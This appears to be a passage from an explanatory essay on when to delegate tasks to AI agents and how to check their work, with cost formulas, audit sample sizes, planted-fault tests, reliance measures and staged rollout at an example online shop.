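The harm from a mistaken belief about an AI system's success rate depends on the stakes. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who thinks a system succeeds 70% of the time when the true rate is 65%. Suppose a check takes 10 minutes and finds every failure, and an unnoticed failure wastes 30 minutes. The check saves an average of 0.35 × 30 = 10.5 minutes, slightly more than it takes. The worker thinks it saves only 0.30 × 30 = 9 minutes, so she skips it and loses an average of half a minute per task. If an unnoticed failure wastes 10 hours, she will check whether she believes the rate is 70% or 65%, so the five-point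 error makes no difference.

The mistake can waste a lot of time when the belief is far from the truth and the stakes are high. If the same worker believed the success rate was 99%, she would expect a check on a task with 10 hours at stake to save 6 minutes, and would skip it. At the true rate of 65%, the check would save 3.5 hours on average.

Correcting people's beliefs may not be enough. In the same model, workers can over-delegate even when they know the true success rate, because they benefit from it. In a company, for example, a developer could save time by skipping a check while somebody else repairs the damage. InfoQ reports a possible sign of this in Atlassian's survey, where engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

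## Choosing and auditing a level of delegation

Six numbers are enough to estimate roughly whether to delegate a task and whether to check the result. The example values below are for a routine change to the online shop's code.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the agent succeeds | 0.95 |
| *a* | Cost of using the agent, including writing the instructions | $5 |
| *v* | Cost of a review | $30 |
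| *d* | Share of faults that the review catches | 0.6 |
| *r* | Cost of repairing a fault that the review catches | $200 |
| *L* | Loss from a fault that nobody catches | $2,000 |

If the developer uses the work unchecked, she pays for the agent and takes the full loss whenever it fails:

unchecked cost = *a* + (1 − *p*)*L*

If she checks the work, she also pays for the review. When the agent has failed, she either catches the fault and repairs it, or misses it and takes the loss:

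checked cost = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[*dr* + (1 − *d*)*L*]

Subtracting the checked cost from the unchecked cost leaves (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*) − *v*. Review therefore pays when

*v* < (1 − *p*)*d*(*L* − *r*)

The right-hand side is the chance of a failure, times the chance that the review catches it, times the money saved by catching it. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.6 × $1,800 = $54, so a $30 review is worth doing. If the review caught only 14% of faults, close to the 13.6% of planted dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, it would be worth at most $12.60.

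She should delegate the task if the cheaper of the two options also costs less than doing it herself, including the expected cost of her own mistakes. If the task takes $60 of her time and she has a 2% chance of causing the same $2,000 loss, her expected cost is $100.

| Option | Review catches 60% | Review catches 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate, unchecked | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| Delegate and check | $81.00 | $122.40 |
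| Do it herself | $100.00 | $100.00 |

She should delegate the task and check the result with the better review, but do it herself if she only has the weaker one, even though the agent is equally good in both cases.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If the review also rejects 5% of good work and each false alarm wastes $100, false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.75 per task. That is only about 9% of the value of a review worth $54, but more than a third of the value of one worth $12.60.

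A review that passes the test can still be the wrong choice, because a cheaper one may do nearly as well. Suppose a quick skim costs $10 and catches 40% of faults, while a full reading costs $40 and catches 60%. The full reading is worth $54, which is more than it costs. But the additional 20% of faults it catches are worth only $18, and catching them costs an extra $30. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) gives a similar rule for comparing each level of checking with the one below it.

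The answer also depends on whose loss *L* measures. If the developer would bear only $500 of the $2,000, a review is worth $9 to her and $54 to her company. The company could set the level of checking itself, or reward reviews that it can observe. In the model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, such rewards lead more workers to check the work they delegate.

### When the loss is unknown

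Many teams can measure time much more easily than they can estimate *L*. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, suggests turning the question around and calculating the loss at which delegation stops paying:

break-even loss = time saved per task ÷ extra faults per task

If an agent saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra faults per 100 tasks, delegation breaks even when each extra fault takes 18 ÷ 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, to fix. The team then only has to judge whether a typical fault takes more or less time than that.

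Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants worked on a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. The break-even loss is about 47 minutes, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer faster than that.

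Review time also limits how much time an agent can save. *GDPval* (2025), a paper on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, estimates the total time when an expert reviews a model's work and redoes it if it isn't good enough. The expert needs 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review one, so even an instant, flawless model could make this process only 3.7 times as fast as the expert working alone. With one attempt by GPT-5, the process was an estimated 1.12 times as fast.

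### How long to check

A reviewer can also choose how long to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/*κ*), where *κ* is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If the agent's failure rate is *q*, the reviewer should stop when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of expected loss:

*q*(*L* − *r*) × (1/*κ*)e^(−*V*/*κ*) = 1

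Solving for *V* gives

*V* = *κ* ln(*q*/*q*₀), where *q*₀ = *κ*/(*L* − *r*)

When the failure rate is below *q*₀, checking takes more time than it saves on average. Suppose a check takes 5 minutes, and a fault takes 10 minutes to repair if the reviewer catches it and 600 minutes if nobody does. Then *q*₀ is 5/590, or 0.85%.

| Agent's failure rate | Best checking time | Tasks with a missed fault |
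|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

A better agent saves checking time but, surprisingly, the finished work has just as many faults (last column) until the agent is good enough to use unchecked. Making faults easier to find does improve the work, since halving *κ* halves *q*₀.

In the model, trusting an agent too much is also worse than trusting it too little. If an agent fails 9% of the time, a reviewer who thinks it fails a tenth as often spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but loses 33.5 minutes on average once missed faults are counted. A reviewer who thinks it fails ten times as often loses only 7 minutes. These figures depend on the assumed search curve, but with any curve, a reviewer who trusts the agent too much never checks for longer or misses fewer faults than one who estimates its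 failure rate correctly.

Lijo tested this on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. Of the drafts, 30% contained a wrong figure. When the instructions gave this true rate, no wrong figure got past the reviewer. When the instructions gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer made about seven fewer lookups per brief, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The experiment covers one model and doesn't show how people would behave, but it suggests that a team using one agent to review another should give the reviewer an audited failure rate.

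### Losses too rare to average

The cost rule works for failures that happen often enough for the team to estimate their rate. Suppose each task also has a one-in-10,000 chance of destroying records worth $1 million. This adds $100 to the average cost of a task, as much as all the ordinary failures in the example. But the team would need about 30,000 audits without such a failure to show that the chance is that low. After 300 such audits, the chance could still be as high as 1%, which would mean an average loss of $10,000 per task.

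An average is also a poor guide when a single loss could put the company out of business. Review doesn't solve this, because a review that catches 60% of faults would still miss 40% of the disastrous ones.

Limiting an agent's access helps even when nobody knows how often it fails. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a hard constraint, as engineers do in fields like aviation, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Pan and colleagues recommend turning an agent's written instructions into permissions and independent checks that the agent can't waive. At the online shop, an agent that answers questions about sales needs to read the orders table but never change it. An agent that migrates the database can work on a copy, and the developer can keep the original until she has compared the two.

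Making actions reversible also reduces the need for review. If a tested backup cuts the loss from a missed fault from $2,000 to $300, and the chance of a fault is 5%, a review that catches 60% of faults is worth at most 0.05 × 0.6 × $300, or $9. The review costs $30, so the developer could skip it.

Reversibility matters more when later work builds on earlier work, because an unnoticed fault can spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the expected harm of an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions left unreviewed. The best choice in the model is to leave 78% of actions unreviewed when the initial harm is a third of the cost of a review, but only 8% when it is 80% of that cost. The model is conceptual and its numbers don't come from data, but a team that ignores the spread of errors will review too little.

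### Auditing a random sample

To estimate *p*, a team can pick finished tasks at random and check them much more thoroughly than usual. For the monthly sales page, that could mean counting the orders by hand. The sample has to be random because checking only tasks that look suspicious or drew complaints would make the agent look worse than it is. It also has to include work that passed the ordinary review, because any remaining faults will be there.

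Even a clean audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of finding no failures in *n* tasks is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make this chance 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Audited tasks, no failures | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 5% |
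| 300 | 1% |

Each type of task needs its own audit sample. Sixty clean audits spread evenly over six types give only ten per type, so the agent could still be failing on a quarter of the tasks of one type, such as database migrations.

The limits also assume that the audit finds every failure. If it finds only 60% of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 60 clean audits is about 8%.

The cost rule determines how many audits are enough to justify dropping review. In the shop example, a $30 review that catches 60% of faults pays only if the agent fails on more than $30 ÷ (0.6 × $1,800), or 2.8%, of tasks. Showing that the failure rate is below 2.8% takes about 107 audits with no failures. In Lijo's experiment, checking all nine figures paid only if the failure rate was above 4.5%. The agent that wrote the drafts made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its failure rate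 below about 2.1%, so its user could have skipped the review.

Most audits will find some failures. Three failures in 60 is a rate of 5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%. Over that range, the review in the example is worth from $11 to $150. If it costs $30, the team should keep it while collecting more data, because checking too much for a few months costs less than checking too little.

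### Planting faults

To estimate *d*, a team can put known faults into work it believes is sound and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 74%.

The team should record each planted fault in full before the review starts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted five errors, one of each type, in each of 30 documents or other pieces of work. They recorded each error's location, original and altered text, type, severity and correct answer. Recording severity matters because a reviewer who finds every minor error but misses every critical one could still score well overall. The team also has to remove the planted faults before anyone uses the work.

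The test also needs to include sound work, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would score 100%. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) compared a rule-based checker with AI judges on 553 planted faults in research claims. The checker caught all the faults, while the AI judges caught 61.8%, or 57.7% when they had a calculator. None of them raised a false alarm on 19 sound cases, but with so few cases, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 15%, by the same formula as for clean audits.

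Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. *FinVerBench* (2026), which puts single errors into financial statements, points out that real misstatements often involve several coordinated changes. For example, a company that inflates its revenue might adjust its costs to keep the profit margin plausible. Detection also depends on the kind of fault. When Lijo's AI reviewer could look up between one and nine lines, it caught 89% of the figures taken from the wrong company, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of fault.

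The exercise can also change how people review. Reviewers tend to miss more faults when faults are rare, and practice can raise their catch rate, as it may have for the participants studied by Dissanayake and colleagues. A team will get a more realistic estimate of their catch rate by planting a few faults among many ordinary tasks over several months.

Another way to estimate *d* is to compare results with and without a reviewer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* does this for a clinician reading medical images with AI help. If a reviewer who detects an error redoes the task, then

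*d* = (success rate with review − agent's success rate) ÷ [(1 − agent's success rate) × reviewer's own success rate]

The AI alone was right on 14 of 38 cases, the clinician alone on 17, and the clinician with the AI on 15. This gives a detection rate of 9.3%, but a difference of one case could have doubled it or reduced it to zero. Planting faults gives a steadier estimate for the same effort because every case then contains a fault to find.

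### After a model change

Pan and colleagues advise retesting the affected parts whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow changes, because evidence from an earlier audit may no longer hold. A new model might succeed more often overall but less often on migrations.

A small team that delegates 20 fixes a month would need 15 months to audit 300 of them, and the agent will probably run on a different model long before then. The team therefore can't realistically show that its agent fails less than 1% of the time. But in three months it can show that the rate is below 5%, and it can use backups and restricted access to limit the damage from the remaining failures.

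A team can retest faster by reusing tasks it has already audited. It can save each task's starting files, instructions and correct results, then have the new model attempt the tasks in a sandbox before it does any live work. The saved tasks will gradually become less representative as the codebase changes, so the team will still need fresh audits.

Regular audits also show when an agent has got worse without an announced change. Suppose a team delegates 50 tasks a week and audits five of them. If the failure rate rises to 10%, the audits have a 41% chance of finding a failure in the first week and an 88% chance within four weeks. After four weeks, the agent will have failed on about 20 tasks, so the audit rate should depend on how many failures the team can tolerate.

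### Tasks the agent never gets

Audits of delegated work can reveal too much delegation but not too little. Each task falls into one of four groups:

| | Agent would succeed | Agent would fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Delegated** | The agent saves work | Someone must catch the failure or bear the loss |
| **Not delegated** | The person does work the agent could have done | The person avoids a failure |

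The counts for a whole type of task are better evidence of over-delegation than a single task in the top-right cell, because an agent that succeeds 95% of the time is often worth using and will still fail sometimes.

Auditing a finished task in the top row shows which column it belongs in. An audit can't place tasks in the bottom row, because the agent never tried them. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, describes over- and under-delegation as invisible until their consequences appear.

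The agent's record on delegated tasks can't show how it would do on the tasks people keep, either. People usually keep the tasks they think are hardest or riskiest, so the agent would probably do worse on them.

A team can use a trial to estimate how many of the tasks it kept for humans the agent would have done successfully. The team picks some of these tasks at random and has the agent attempt them in a sandbox, but uses only the human's work. If a team keeps 80 tasks in a quarter and the agent succeeds on 15 of 20 in a trial, it would probably have succeeded on about 60 of the 80, with a 95% confidence interval of 41 to 73. Each trial takes less work than auditing a delegated task from scratch because the auditor can compare the agent's result with the human's.

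Success in a trial isn't always a reason to delegate. At a 75% success rate, the $2,000 loss in the cost rule would make delegating much more expensive than doing the work by hand.

### Measuring reliance

Even when an agent has a good record, a team needs to know whether its people accept the right work. Researchers who study AI advice have developed separate measures for accepting bad work and rejecting good work.

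Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have the person make a decision, see the AI's advice and then make a final decision. They calculate two rates:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* covers cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person stuck with the original answer.

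People with low relative AI reliance reject help they need, and people with low relative self-reliance give up correct answers when the AI disagrees.

Recording a person's initial decision prevents their own errors from being counted as over-reliance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) explains that the traditional approach counts any wrong answer that matches wrong advice as over-reliance. But the person may have chosen that answer before seeing the advice.

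In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. Without explanations, they switched to correct advice 30% of the time and kept their own correct answers 72% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its judgement, they switched to correct advice 39% of the time, an increase of borderline statistical significance, but kept their own correct answers about as often as before. People may have had good reason to be sceptical of the AI, because the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was right only half the time.

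A single combined score would hide such differences. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points, but people corrected the AI's mistakes slightly less often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%). The explanations made people follow the AI a little more but did not clearly help them recognise its mistakes.

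#### Accepting too much or accepting the wrong things

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how often a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare the person's score with that of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They object to judging each decision by its outcome, because following an AI that is very likely to be right is reasonable even if the AI turns out to be wrong.

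Suppose an analyst and an agent disagree on ten figures. The agent is right about six and the analyst about four. She accepts seven of the agent's figures, four of which are correct. She keeps her own figures for the other three, and one of those is correct, so she ends up with five correct figures.

| Decision-maker | Agent's figures accepted | Correct figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses perfectly | 6 | 10 |
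| Must accept seven but chooses the best seven | 7 | 9 |
| The analyst | 7 | 5 |
| Always accepts the agent's figure | 10 | 6 |

She loses one correct answer by accepting one figure too many (the gap between 10 and 9), which Guo and colleagues call the reliance loss. She loses four more by choosing the wrong seven to accept (the gap between 9 and 5), which they call the discrimination loss. Telling her to trust the agent less would barely help. She needs a better way to tell which figures are wrong, and until she has one, she would do slightly better by accepting all ten.

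The example exaggerates what she could achieve, because nobody can choose perfectly without hindsight. Guo and colleagues had the same problem when every case was different, so they also calculated a more cautious version of the ideal score and reached the same conclusions.

In one experiment, people answered law school admission questions with AI advice, and the researchers suspected that explanations had made them rely too much on the AI. A reanalysis found that people did rely on it more than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from misjudging which questions to follow the AI on.

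These measures take a lot of work to use with agents, because asking people to decide first means asking them to do the task themselves. A team could do this for a sample of tasks, or ask for something smaller. For example, before opening the agent's report, the shop's manager could write down roughly how much revenue she expects from returning customers and which orders should count. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) suggests a more direct test: checking whether the task still succeeds when the AI is wrong. A coding team could do this by planting a fault in a copy of the project and putting it through every review and test to see whether any of them stops it.

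### Routing by confidence

If each task came with its own chance of success, a team could review only some of them. Rabanser and colleagues describe three possible responses to an agent's confidence: act on the work, verify it or defer to someone else. The cost rule gives the thresholds. With the example values and the review that catches 60% of faults, the cheapest options are:

| Chance of success | Cheapest option |
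|---|---|
| Above 97.2% | Delegate, unchecked |
| 92.9% to 97.2% | Delegate and check |
| Below 92.9% | Do it by hand |

The middle band is only about four points wide, so if an estimate is five points too high, a team could end up using unreviewed work from a task that nobody should have delegated. Agents' own confidence scores are often off by much more, so a team should use them to route tasks only if good work has scored higher than bad work on tasks the team has audited. The team should also keep auditing a random sample of the work that skips review, because an overconfident agent's failures will end up there.

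The type of task may be a better guide than the agent's confidence. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% of developers already matched models to the difficulty of the task, and 41% used different models for different stages, such as planning and implementation.

Choosing task types by their audit results can make them look more reliable than they are. Lijo gives an example in which an agent has an 80% success rate on every type of task, and a team audits ten attempts at each. By luck, about 38% of the types will have nine or ten successes. The team might label these reliable and report an average success rate of 93%, although the true rate is still 80%. The team can avoid this by using half the audits to choose the types and the other half to estimate their success rates.

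An agent can also route some tasks back to a person by stopping when it lacks the information to continue. Pan and colleagues count this as reliable behaviour. If a team scored every unfinished task as a failure, an agent that stopped to ask for help would score no better than one that guessed wrong.

### Releasing in stages

A team doesn't have to settle on one level of delegation from the start. V and colleagues cite a proposal to specify, before deployment, what people may delegate to an agent, how its authority can grow and who oversees it. For small fixes at the online shop, the stages might look like this:

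| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Work on copies, with nobody using the results | Delegating and checking would cost less than doing the work by hand |
| Full review | Propose fixes, all of which a person reviews | The audited failure rate is low enough that review no longer pays |
| Sampled review | Merge low-risk fixes without review, while a person audits a random sample | The failure rate stays low after the next model change |

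The last stage should still exclude fixes to the code that charges customers' cards. The agent also shouldn't get wider access when it moves to that stage, because the audits only cover what it could do when the team ran them.

It helps to fix the conditions in advance. Suppose the team will drop full review after 60 clean audits in a row. An agent that fails 5% of the time has a 5% chance of passing on the first attempt, but it will pass eventually if the team restarts the count after every failure. A strict condition also holds back good agents, since one that fails only 1% of the time has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 60 audits. A larger sample that allows a few failures would separate the two agents better.

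Stages also guard against sudden changes in how people work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* presents a model in which a small improvement in the agent can lead someone who is poor at checking to switch from doing a task by hand to delegating it unchecked. The quality of the finished work can then fall even though the agent has improved. Requiring a period of full review lets the team find out how well it checks work before it depends on the agent.

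The team can also release each change in stages. If the shop shows a new checkout page to 5% of its customers for a day and can switch it off, a fault that appears that day affects about a twentieth as many people. This lowers *L* for faults that show up quickly, such as a payment button that doesn't work. It doesn't lower *L* much for a fault that appears only at the end of the month, like the missing orders on the sales page.
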